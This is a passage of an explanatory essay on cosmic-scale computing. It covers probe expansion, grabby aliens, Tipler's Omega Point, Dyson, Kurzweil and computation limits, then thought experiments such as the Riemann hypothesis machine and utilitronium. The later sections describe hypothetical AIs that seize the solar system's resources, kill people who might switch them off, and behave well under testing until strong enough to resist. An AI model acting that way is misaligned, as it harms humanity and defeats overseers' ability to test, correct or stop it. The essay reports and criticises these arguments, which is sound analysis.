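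The collectors would then power electromagnetic guns to launch the probes, each carrying a 30-gram replicator and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg compared three kinds of rocket.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch mass | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Speed | 0.5c | 0.8c | 0.99c |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
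| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to power all launches | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |

The expansion of space limits how far such probes can go. The energy figures are correct if the probes work, but the probe designs are optimistic. The fission rocket has to burn or throw away all but a millionth of its mass, including its engine. To avoid dust, every probe has to fold up until its cross-section is one square centimetre. At the density of water, the five-kilogram probe would be a needle 50 metres long, and the fusion probe, which gives the paper its title, would be 150 kilometres long. A wider probe would need a shield, which Armstrong and Sandberg mention but leave out of their design.

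Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of the dust matters just as much. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. They calculated that 31 antimatter probes would be needed for the farthest galaxies, but ten times as much large dust would raise that number to about 700 trillion. They conceded that leaving our local group of galaxies would then be difficult. None of this would prevent slower expansion within the galaxy.

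Probes that fly straight to their targets also weaken Hanson's argument. Two or three generations of probes could reach every star within range, which leaves little time for selection to produce colonists who care only about speed. *Space races* adds that this plan uses few resources but is not the fastest, so rivals within a civilisation might still push the civilisation towards more wasteful methods. Armstrong and Sandberg also expected a dominant group to send "police probes" to stop others from escaping or seizing galaxies. These could stay hidden and leave everything else alone, like Atkins's guards.

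If expansion is this easy, aliens could have come from much further away. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. They thought this counted against killer probes like Leitl's. Such probes would miss very few places, so any survivors should be at a remote time or in a peculiar location, and humanity does not seem to be in either.

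### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argued that humanity does live at a peculiar time, because it appeared surprisingly early. If evolution must pass through n very unlikely steps to produce a technological species, the chance that all of them happen on a planet within time t is proportional to tⁿ. With n = 6, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so most technological species should appear far in the future.

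Hanson and colleagues explain the early date by arguing that new species can arise only until "grabby" civilisations fill the universe. These civilisations spread at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new species from arising there. The model does not require them to build computronium, but a conversion wave would fit the description.

The model has three parameters: the rate at which grabby civilisations appear, the speed at which they expand, and n. Hanson and colleagues estimated the rate from humanity's date of arrival and the speed from the absence of visible alien civilisations. If the speed were below about a third of the speed of light, people would probably see huge alien regions in the sky. Their overall estimate is more than half the speed of light. They concluded that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and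 that our descendants could meet one 200 million to two billion years from now.

S. Jay Olson had used the same selection effect in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015). He found about an even chance of seeing no civilisations expanding at 0.9c, even if humanity had arrived unusually late. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016), he considered two fronts that meet and stop, as Leitl had expected them to. Their border would be a hyperboloid, curving around the civilisation that started later. If astronomers saw two fast fronts, humanity would probably be trapped, running into one or the other whichever way it expanded.

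The argument from earliness depends on the tⁿ rule and on how long planets stay habitable. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), Olson did not use the tⁿ rule and found humanity only slightly early, even without expanding aliens. With n = 6, humanity would be among the first 11 per cent of arrivals even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years, which could be a coincidence. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, as those around small stars might, humanity would be among the first 1 per cent, and a deadline becomes a much more attractive explanation. The estimate of speed assumes that grabby civilisations exist, but their absence would be a simpler explanation for the empty sky.

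### What an empty sky can show

Hanson's two models differ on what lies behind the front. In 1998 he expected a burnt-over region that might look almost natural from a distance, while in his grabby model the region looks permanently different. Searches for waste heat can test only the grabby model. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* describes a study of roughly three million galaxies in which Brian Lacki found none completely enclosed in very cold machinery. He concluded that civilisations using the power of a whole galaxy effectively do not exist.

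*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses the standard rule that if a search of N galaxies finds nothing, the true share of galaxies with the target is probably below 3/N. For Lacki's three million galaxies, that limit is one in a million. But the rule treats each galaxy as a separate trial, and a conversion wave would take over whole neighbourhoods at once, so three million galaxies in one unconverted region may be weak evidence about the next region. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), the bubbles in Olson's models are typically about a billion light years away.

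Expansion might also be too quiet to see. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) proposed ten-kilogram seeds travelling at only 0.01c. Launching one would take 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about nine hours of the sunlight falling on a square kilometre near the Earth. At that speed, a seed would cross the galaxy in ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also reports that the choice of propulsion changes the time needed to colonise the galaxy only by a factor of about a hundred. A civilisation could therefore fill the galaxy without Leitl's speed, but would need that speed to catch the inhabitants by surprise. A front at 0.01c would give people 100 light years away 9,900 years of warning, if they could see it.

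Ivliev expected advanced machines to copy themselves slowly and under control, because runaway copying would endanger their makers too. He inferred from the absence of alien probes that no old civilisation capable of building such machines arose within reach of the solar system. That inference is too strong, because nobody has searched the asteroids closely enough to find a ten-kilogram machine, and probes that convert very little matter would leave the sky looking as it does now.

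## Tipler and Kurzweil: a whole universe turned into a computer

An unopposed conversion wave would continue until it ran out of matter. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote the best-known accounts of how this would end. Tipler expected life to perform infinitely many computations in the last moments of a collapsing universe. Kurzweil expected intelligence to fill the universe, perhaps before 2200.

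### The Omega Point

Tipler set out his theory with the cosmologist John Barrow in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), then alone in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He treated life as information processing and a person as a computer program. *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (Tipler, 1989) gave three conditions for life to continue forever. Information processing must continue somewhere until the end of time, the total amount processed must be infinite, and the amount stored must grow without limit. If storage were limited, an immortal mind would eventually start repeating itself.

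Sandberg summarised the story in *The Tiplerian Scenario*. Self-copying probes fill the universe while it is still expanding. The expansion stops after about 10¹⁸ years, long after the last stars have died, and the universe begins to shrink and heat up. Solid computers melt, so minds have to move into patterns in hot plasma. They shift matter on an enormous scale to make the universe collapse faster in some directions than in others, and live on the energy this provides. Near the end they have enough computing power to simulate everyone who ever lived. Tipler called the final state the Omega Point, a phrase he took from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and identified it with God.

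The uneven collapse also keeps the minds in contact. If the universe shrinks first in one direction and then in another, light can travel all the way round it, whereas in an even collapse distant regions would run out of time to exchange signals. Tipler needed light to make this trip infinitely many times. In *Cosmological Limits on Computation* (1986), he concluded that infinite processing and storage are possible only in a closed universe, one of finite volume, whose parts all remain in contact to the end.

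### Infinitely many computations in a finite time

The number of bits that minds can erase is the power available divided by the Landauer limit, added up over time:

N = ∫ P/(kT ln 2) dt

Let t be the time left before the end. In a strongly uneven collapse, the volume shrinks in proportion to t, while the energy density of the unevenness grows as 1/t². The total energy therefore grows as 1/t, and the power that minds could draw from it grows as 1/t². Erasing a bit takes more energy as the temperature rises, but the temperature rises no faster than 1/t. The number of erasures per second therefore grows at least as fast as 1/t, which makes the total up to t = 0 infinite. In the slowest case, minds would do as much computing between a tenth and a hundredth of a second before the end as they did between one second and a tenth. This series of intervals has no last member, so the minds would never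 experience the end of the collapse.

This relies on untested physics. General relativity probably fails about 10⁻⁴³ seconds before the end, when quantum effects on gravity become important. Between one second before the end and that moment, the time left shrinks tenfold only 43 times. In the slowest case, each tenfold drop allows the same amount of computing, so known physics allows 43 such amounts, not infinitely many. Sandberg reports that Tipler placed the resurrection of the dead far later, when the number of seconds left has at least ten billion zeros after the decimal point.

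The physicists George Ellis and David Coule objected that the Bekenstein bound leaves a shrinking universe with less and less room for information. Tipler replied in *Genesis* that, if they were right, the total entropy of the universe would have to fall, breaking the second law of thermodynamics, well before the collapse reached energies at which known physics might fail. This is a reasonable answer, but it does not explain how anyone would build a memory in those conditions.

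### Dyson's cold universe

In *Time Without End*, Freeman Dyson (1979) had already explored whether life could be endless in the opposite kind of universe, one that expands and cools forever. He assumed that a creature could be copied at a lower temperature and that the copy's thoughts would slow in proportion. At half the temperature, the copy would think half as fast and use half as much energy per thought, so it would need only a quarter of the power.

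The difficulty is getting rid of heat. Dyson showed that as a very cold body gets colder, the most heat it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than the heat its thinking produces. Below a certain temperature, a mind could no longer stay awake all the time. Dyson's solution was for minds to hibernate while their radiators kept running.

In Dyson's example, the temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall as t⁻³ᐟ⁸, where t is the age of the universe. The average rate of thinking falls as t⁻³ᐟ⁴, so the total amount of thinking grows without limit. Power use falls as t⁻⁹ᐟ⁸, so the total energy used is finite. A society as complex as the humanity of 1979 could think forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours. It would have to wait until the universe was sixteen times as old to double its total experience.

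Dyson also tried a collapsing universe and gave up on it. Minds there would need infinite energy, whether they stayed close to the rising background temperature and had a finite amount of experience, or heated up faster and had an infinite amount. Tipler's uneven collapse supplies that energy. If the minds' temperature rises as 1/t, with t again the time left, Dyson's formulas give infinite experience and an energy requirement that grows as 1/t, the same rate at which the energy of the unevenness grows.

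### Kurzweil's sixth epoch

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divided history into six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, life, brains, and technology. In the fifth, people merge with their technology, and in the sixth, their intelligence reorganises the matter and energy around it to compute as well as possible, then spreads outward from the Earth.

Kurzweil got his dates by extending a curve. During the twentieth century, the computing power that a thousand dollars could buy rose from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁸ calculations a second, and the growth rate increased. He projected that the same money would buy 10⁶⁰ calculations a second by 2100. A trillion dollars would then buy 10⁶⁹, which he thought would require 0.05 per cent of the solar system's mass, or 10²⁷ kilograms. That is about six times all the solid material outside the Sun, so the builders would also need hydrogen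 and helium from the giant planets or the Sun. If the Sun were the only power source, at most one calculation in 10²² could erase a bit at room temperature.

Kurzweil expected computing to reach the limits of what the solar system could support early in the twenty-second century. Swarms of microscopic self-copying robots would then carry it outward at close to the speed of light. Citing Lloyd, he put the capacity of the whole universe at 10⁹⁰ calculations a second. This is too low, because dividing the energy of his 10⁸⁰ particles by Planck's constant, as he describes, gives about 10¹⁰³ if they are hydrogen atoms. On his projected curve, civilisation would reach far higher totals before 2200, but only if it could get round the speed-of-light limit. Otherwise, he thought, filling the universe would take billions of years.

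The date for the universe therefore depends entirely on faster-than-light travel or some shortcut through space. Kurzweil said he would bet on finding a way around the speed of light within a couple of hundred years, though he called this speculation. He accepted that neither entangled particles nor galaxies receding faster than light can carry a message faster than light, and put more hope in wormholes, hypothetical tunnels between distant places. He also argued that a vast intelligence would be strongly motivated to find a way, but this only suggests that it would search thoroughly, not that it would succeed. At the speed of light, machines that left in 2100 would have reached fewer than 20,000 of the galaxy's hundred billion or more stars by 2200.

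Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the six epochs and describes the sixth as turning ordinary matter into computronium. It also keeps his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. Most of the book is about the years before 2045.

### The accelerating universe

In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that distant exploding stars were fainter, and so further away, than they would be if gravity were slowing the expansion of the universe. This meant that the expansion is speeding up. Whatever causes the acceleration is called dark energy. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density stays the same as space expands.

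If the acceleration continues, the universe will never collapse, and Tipler's minds will not have the energy that the collapse would have supplied. Continued acceleration would also put most galaxies permanently out of reach. Even a probe that left today at the speed of light could never reach a galaxy now more than about 16 billion light years away, and the region within that distance is about a twentieth of the volume of the observable universe. Without a way around the speed-of-light limit, Kurzweil's civilisation could never fill the rest.

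Dyson's scheme also fails in an accelerating universe. His minds have to keep cooling forever to make a finite store of energy last, but an accelerating universe has a horizon that gives off a faint heat, much as a black hole does. The horizon's temperature is only about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, yet Ćirković and Radujkov point out in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* that the universe may never get any colder than this. On the simplest calculation, the background radiation will reach this minimum in a little over a trillion years, though other sources of heat will probably make it take far longer.

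### Krauss and Starkman's bound

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Krauss and Starkman calculated the most that any civilisation could compute in such a universe. They imagined self-copying machines spreading at nearly the speed of light. The machines would turn all the matter they met into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and beam the energy home.

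The horizon is at a distance of c/H, where H is the rate of expansion, or about 14 billion light years. Only matter within half that distance is useful, because light sent home from further out would never arrive. That leaves an eighth of the volume. The expansion also stretches the returning light and weakens it, which Krauss and Starkman counted as another factor of eight. The civilisation can therefore collect a sixty-fourth of the matter's energy:

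E = Ωc⁵/(128GH)

Here Ω is matter's share of the universe's energy, about 0.3. The result is 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. (The second factor should be nearer a third than an eighth. Krauss and Starkman allowed for matter thinning out as space expands, but not for the matching growth in volume. Correcting this roughly triples the bound.)

The civilisation gets the most computation from this energy by saving it until the universe is as cold as it will ever be. Erasing a bit then takes about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so the energy is enough to erase 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. At today's background temperature, it would erase only about 10⁹⁰. Computing where the matter already is would not help, because each distant computer would have only a limited time before it lost contact with home.

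Reversible computers could take more steps than this. But Krauss and Starkman get the same number when they calculate how much information the energy could store, so even a civilisation running on reversible computers would eventually run out of new states and repeat itself. Dyson estimated that humanity processes about 10³³ bits a second. At that rate, 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits would still last for 4 × 10⁷⁹ years.

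Exponential growth would use them up much sooner. Krauss and Starkman concluded that no civilisation could sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, for more than 600 years. The bound is about 2³⁹⁹, and 399 doublings at eighteen months each take 598 years, so the 600-year figure fits a civilisation that starts with a single bit. One Nvidia H100 already does about 3 × 10²² calculations a year, and doubling from there would reach the bound in about 490 years.

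Even 490 years is far too long an estimate, because collecting the energy would take billions of years. Suppose the civilisation can use only the matter that light-speed machines have had time to reach, and each calculation erases one bit at today's background temperature. Starting from one H100, it would exhaust every star within reach after about 260 years. Kurzweil also expected exponential growth to "hit a wall" in the twenty-second century, so he and his critics roughly agree on this point.

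### Could the acceleration stop?

In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler conceded that his theory would be false if the universe's expansion accelerated forever, but he argued that it could not. *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography* (2001) had already given his reason, starting from Stephen Hawking's calculation that black holes slowly evaporate and destroy the information inside them. Quantum mechanics forbids the destruction of information, so Tipler concluded that the universe must end before any black hole finishes evaporating. Hawking changed his mind in 2004 and accepted that the information gets out. Tipler kept his argument because, he said, the other explanations needed new laws of physics and his did not. That may be a reason to prefer his explanation, but it cannot show that the universe has to collapse.

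Tipler also suggested how life might stop the universe's expansion from accelerating. He thought that the excess of matter over antimatter causes the acceleration by keeping the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, slightly above its lowest energy. If civilisations annihilated matter for fuel, the field would fall to that lowest energy and the universe could collapse. They would have to do this everywhere, including places our descendants can never reach, so he inferred that other civilisations exist, roughly one in each region the size of our horizon. No experiment supports the link between the Higgs field and the acceleration. Tipler also wrongly predicted in 1994 that the Higgs particle would have a mass of about 220 gigaelectronvolts, and physicists found it in 2012 at 125.

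In *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, Barrow and a colleague showed that life could draw energy from slight unevenness in the universe's expansion and process an infinite amount of information without any collapse. A cosmological constant would probably prevent this too, because, as Ćirković and Radujkov note, it smooths the unevenness away.

Recent measurements have made it less certain that dark energy is constant. In 2024 and 2025 the DESI team, which uses an instrument in Arizona to map millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening. Combined with other data, the 2025 results favoured a changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of exploding stars the team used. Physicists usually want five to claim a discovery. Later that year, a recalibration of the set that had given 4.2 reduced the figure to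 3.2.

If dark energy faded to nothing, the expansion would slow down but not reverse. There would no longer be a minimum temperature, so Krauss and Starkman's bound would not apply, and Dyson's minds might again be able to survive forever. Tipler's scenario needs a collapse, which in a universe as nearly flat as ours would probably require dark energy to become negative. In 2025 the physicist Henry Tye and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the new data, in which the universe stops growing in about 11 billion years and ends about 20 billion years from now. But the measurements describe only the past, and other models fit them without any collapse. Even a collapse of this kind would not fit Tipler's theory, since his 2001 paper ruled out universes that recollapse because of a negative cosmological constant.

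## What the computers would be for: the Riemann hypothesis machine and utilitronium

Tipler proposed that the last computers in the universe would be used to bring back the dead. Most other writers on conversion were vaguer about the purpose of the computing, and Moravec's robots would convert matter just to keep up with their neighbours. In two thought experiments, a mind without rivals wants the matter for a specific purpose. One machine converts the solar system to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and the other fills space with utilitronium, matter that feels as much pleasure as physics allows.

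### The Riemann hypothesis machine

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a formula whose value depends on all the prime numbers. Riemann conjectured that the points where this function equals zero, apart from a set that is easy to describe, all lie on one straight line. If they do, the primes stay as close to their average spacing as they can.

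Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, suggested that a machine designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build supercomputers, according to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*. The entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, names him only as a possible source of the idea. In its version, the machine turns the solar system into computronium. Minsky found such disasters hard to take seriously because he expected people to test an AI thoroughly before they used it.

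The idea was in print by 2001, when Yudkowsky discussed it in *Creating Friendly AI*. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into "a giant calculating device", killing the person who asked. Bostrom blamed the designers for turning a subgoal into a supergoal. People want theorems for the sake of other things, such as understanding or safer codes, but the theorem would be this machine's only goal. He also ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly by probability. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, and ahead of accidental grey goo.

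In the better-known version, from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom returned to the Riemann hypothesis in *Superintelligence* (2014), and this time the computronium includes the atoms of the people who once cared about the answer. A paperclip maker needs matter for its product, but the Riemann machine would use the solar system only as a tool, because the answer it computes is a single bit, true or false.

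### From a theorem to a catastrophe

The reasoning starts from what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He adds that some things, including energy, computers and not being switched off, are useful for very different goals, which he calls instrumental convergence. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, also lists the claim that a machine that had improved itself enough could control any resource on Earth, including people. Together these claims make catastrophe a plausible default outcome.

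The machine would have very little reason to kill people for their atoms. All living people together weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, roughly one part in 250 trillion of the solid material in the solar system. The risk that people might switch it off would be a stronger reason. People would also die if the machine used the Earth, one of the largest pieces of rock in the solar system, as raw material.

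It is less clear how much the computers would help. By 2021, mathematicians had checked about 12 trillion of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros by computer and found all of them on the critical line. A larger computer could check more, but no finite number of checks can prove a statement about infinitely many zeros, so the machine would have to look for a proof.

Trying every possible proof in turn would make almost no progress, because each extra character multiplies the number of candidates by 256. If testing a candidate erased just one bit, a room-temperature computer using the Sun's whole output would need about 100 million years to test every text of up to 26 characters. Krauss and Starkman's limit for a whole civilisation, about 10¹²⁰ erasures, would raise the maximum length to 49 characters. Extra hardware is therefore much more useful to a machine that already has good ideas about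 where to look, and even then the returns may diminish steeply. The argument still holds, because a machine whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis would accept any gain, however small.

### Why the machine might not stop

Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, nobody knew whether a machine built to settle it would ever finish. If the hypothesis had been false, a long enough calculation would have found a zero off the critical line. But it could have been true without following from the usual axioms of mathematics, and then the search would never have ended.

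Bostrom's own reply in *Superintelligence* applies to any finite goal. He imagined an AI that has to make at least a million paperclips. After making and counting them, it is almost certain of success, but its sensors or memory could be wrong, so a sensible machine would never put the chance of failure at exactly zero. Making more paperclips, or recounting them, would reduce that chance slightly, so the machine should carry on if it has no other use for its resources. The Riemann machine could likewise go on checking its proof on more and more computers.

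A small sum shows what this depends on. Suppose that a machine using R data centres has a chance ε/R of having accepted a false proof. If it cares only about being right, its score is

1 − ε/R

This always rises with R, so the machine never has enough data centres. Now suppose that its designers subtract a small cost c for each one. The score becomes

1 − ε/R − cR

and is highest when R = √(ε/c). If ε is one in a million and c is one in ten billion, the machine builds 100 data centres and stops.

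Bostrom allowed for this, writing that the machine would continue unless it had a special kind of motivation or its goal penalised very wide effects on the world. His point is therefore about goals that include no penalties, and a designer could add one. Measuring what should be penalised is hard. A machine penalised for each data centre it builds might take over other people's instead, and a designer who penalises "effects on the world" has to distinguish the effects that people want from those that they don't.

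A superintelligent machine would surely know that nobody wanted the solar system dismantled, as critics often object, but it could know this without wanting the same thing. A machine whose only goal was the proof would use the knowledge to predict who might try to stop it. The objection works better against the thought experiment's assumption that the machine is given its goal in one sentence and pursues it to the letter. Today's AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, so they probably acquire a mix of aims and habits. A machine with a single goal now looks unlikely to arise by accident, though the mix can also include aims that nobody intended.

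Bostrom pointed out a weakness in Minsky's trust in testing. A machine that is clever enough to know it is being tested, but too weak to win a fight, has good reason to behave well until it is stronger. Testing would still catch machines that misbehave before they are clever enough to hide it.

### The proof of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. According to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One step of that argument uses a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

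The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day after the proof's release, "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement. Several separate programs had then checked the proof itself. Two of these programs have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

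The thought experiment made the problem look much harder than it was. Minsky and Bostrom needed a question so difficult that a machine might use a planet's worth of computers to answer it. According to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for six weeks on existing computers. By comparison, Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury takes 31 years. Mathematicians had also overestimated the difficulty. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to stand until 2035, and that a month before the proof the mathematician Terence Tao thought people and AI might prove it by 2050.

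ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that in September OpenAI spent $15 million running 10,000 AI systems in parallel on another of the problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. If all of that money had gone on electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, it would have bought as much energy as the Sun gives off in less than two trillionths of a second.

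The proof also rules out an endless search, because it needs only the standard axioms. A Riemann machine built today would have no reason to convert the solar system into computers to find the answer. It could do so only to become more certain. After rechecking the programs that checked the Lean code, it could check whether the chips had all failed in the same way, and then look for a contradiction in set theory itself. The Lean community stopped after a day, at "full confidence".

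The argument about goals is unaffected, because it would apply equally to a machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The work on the proof didn't test the argument either. In August 2026 Anthropic described a case in which someone asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, which is almost exactly the request in the thought experiment. Claude failed, but it found a smaller new result on the way, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This is mildly reassuring, because it shows that a capable system can treat such a request as a job that ends. But Claude, unlike Bostrom's machine, had neither the proof as its only final goal nor enough power to take whatever resources it could use.

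Some mathematicians were unhappy with the proof because it did not give people an understanding of why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that no human understood the argument yet. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports a complaint by Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University that the proof did not answer the question "why?" This objection bears on how people word their goals. With this proof, a machine told to settle whether the hypothesis is true would have finished, but one told to make people understand why it is true would have hardly begun and would need to keep them alive.

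### The case for utilitronium

Utilitronium, also called hedonium, is matter arranged to produce the most happiness per unit of mass or energy. A utilitronium shockwave is a spreading wave that converts matter into utilitronium. Computronium might be an intermediate step toward utilitronium. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that makes computronium and uses it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. To get more pleasure from the same resources, the AI leaves out memory, language, the senses and anything else that pleasure does not require. It simulates what remains as coarsely as it can, looks up the results of common calculations instead of repeating them, and lets many minds share most of their machinery.

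Hardly anyone thinks it would be good to turn the solar system into a computer for working on the Riemann hypothesis. Utilitronium is harder to dismiss, because the case for it rests on premises that many utilitarians accept.

The argument for utilitronium begins with hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* defends a version of this view by arguing that someone who had never felt anything good or bad would have no idea what it means for something to be valuable in itself. The usual objection, which goes back to David Hume, is that a fact about how an experience feels cannot by itself establish what ought to exist. Even if the essay is right about where people get the idea of value, they may since have applied it to other things, such as knowledge or friendship.

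The argument also assumes that people should produce as much of this good as possible. *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism* (Rosenqvist, 2020) defines the theory in its title as the view that an act is right if and only if it produces at least as much pleasure minus pain as any alternative. But someone can value a thing without wanting to maximise it. Mulgan's *Utilitarianism* contrasts promoting what is valuable with honouring it, which may mean protecting existing examples. A person who honours happiness would not kill a happy population to make room for a happier one.

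The case for utilitronium also assumes that total enjoyment is what matters, no matter who has it. The philosopher Robert Nozick attacked this idea in 1974 with his "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more enjoyment than anyone else from every resource that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Utilitronium would fit that description, and it could grow to the size of a galaxy.

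Finally, the argument requires that some arrangement of matter be far better than people at producing pleasure. The Sun's output could run about 2 × 10²⁵ devices that each used as much power as a human brain, or more than 10¹⁵ for every person now alive. Even if each device were only as happy as an ordinary person, replacing humanity with them would multiply total happiness by the same factor. Anyone who accepts all of these premises, and thinks the wave is possible, has to conclude that starting it would be right and that sparing the Earth would be wrong.

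The result might not be pure bliss, however. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, argued that if better experiences cost more and more to produce, robots trying to maximise total welfare would not perfect each planet. They would settle for mediocre experiences on a larger number of planets. In a simple version, reaching a planet costs F, and bringing it to a quality q costs q², where 1 is perfect. The cost per unit of welfare is then

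F/q + q

which is lowest when q = √F. If reaching a planet costs a hundredth as much as perfecting it, the robots should stop at a tenth of the best possible quality. They would aim higher as the nearby planets ran out and new ones became expensive to reach.

### Pearce's alternative

The British philosopher David Pearce has written more about utilitronium than almost anyone, though he does not campaign for it. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and is best known for *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), which calls for an end to suffering in all sentient life. Pearce (2019) observed in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* that the prospect of utilitronium "leaves almost everyone cold". One reason he gave is that people expect to lose themselves. If their matter became utilitronium, the intense, uniform bliss that followed would not seem to be theirs.

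Pearce's alternative is a life of "gradients" of bliss. People's moods would still rise and fall in response to events, but their worst moods would be better than the best moods today. This would mean changing the level of happiness to which each person tends to return. He thinks that even such a radical change would intuitively leave most of a person's values, memories and preferences in place. He has also doubted whether a utilitronium shockwave counts as a benign outcome of superintelligence.

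The objection that the self would be lost will not persuade a strict classical utilitarian, who doesn't mind whose pleasure it is. Pearce, though, is a negative utilitarian, who gives ending suffering priority over adding pleasure. Ludwig Raal discussed this difference with him in a 2025 interview. For a negative utilitarian, the main attraction of the shockwave is that nothing behind it would suffer. Gradients of bliss would also end suffering on any planet that adopted them, without eliminating its inhabitants.

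### Would it feel anything?

The case for utilitronium depends on knowing which arrangements of matter feel anything, and nobody knows this. Writing about simulated people, Bostrom (2003) assumed that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in enough detail, for example down to single synapses, and he called this assumption quite widely accepted. But it does not cover hedonium, which leaves out most of the brain and simplifies the rest. A full copy of a happy person could be conscious while a stripped-down reward circuit felt nothing. Pearce doubts that even the full copy would be conscious. He argues that digital computers cannot bind many separate events into one experience, as brains do, so on his view computronium would feel no happiness whatever programs it ran.

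Experiments would be of limited help. Scientists who study pleasure rely heavily on what people report or how animals behave, and Bostrom's hedonium has neither language nor a body. A theory of consciousness that worked well on people might support the prediction that hedonium feels pleasure, but nobody could check that directly. If the prediction was wrong, the wave would replace every mind in its path with matter that felt nothing.

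A determined utilitarian could answer that the stakes justify the risk, since even a one-in-a-million chance of gaining more than 10¹⁵ times as much happiness would look like an excellent bet. But if people know so little about which arrangement feels bliss, they can hardly be sure that theirs would not feel agony, and an equal chance of agony would cancel the expected gain.

Waiting would also lose very little, even by utilitarian standards. A light-speed probe could still reach anything within about 16 billion light years. In today's distances, that radius shrinks by about one light year every year, so the reachable volume falls by roughly one part in five billion a year. A thousand years of research into consciousness would reduce the eventual happiness by about one part in five million, and could easily change the odds by far more than that.

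Sparing people would also take few resources. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that even if hedonism were true, humanity could keep the Milky Way and leave the rest of the accessible universe, which he put at a hundred billion galaxies, to hedonium. The fastest probes Armstrong and Sandberg considered could reach only about four billion, but one galaxy is still a tiny share of those. A strict maximiser would refuse this compromise, but someone who thought hedonism was probably right would have good reason to accept it, because they might be wrong.

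### De Garis and intelligence for its own sake

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, justified enormous computers without appealing to a theorem or to pleasure. In the 1990s, at a laboratory in Kyoto, he used one of Toffoli and Margolus's CAM-8 machines to grow artificial neural networks inside a cellular automaton. He hoped to reach a billion neurons by 2001 but fell short. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he defended what he called cosmism, the view that people should build "artilects", or godlike artificial intellects, even at some risk to the human race. He expected a war between cosmists and their opponents, the Terrans, to kill billions of people before the end of this century.

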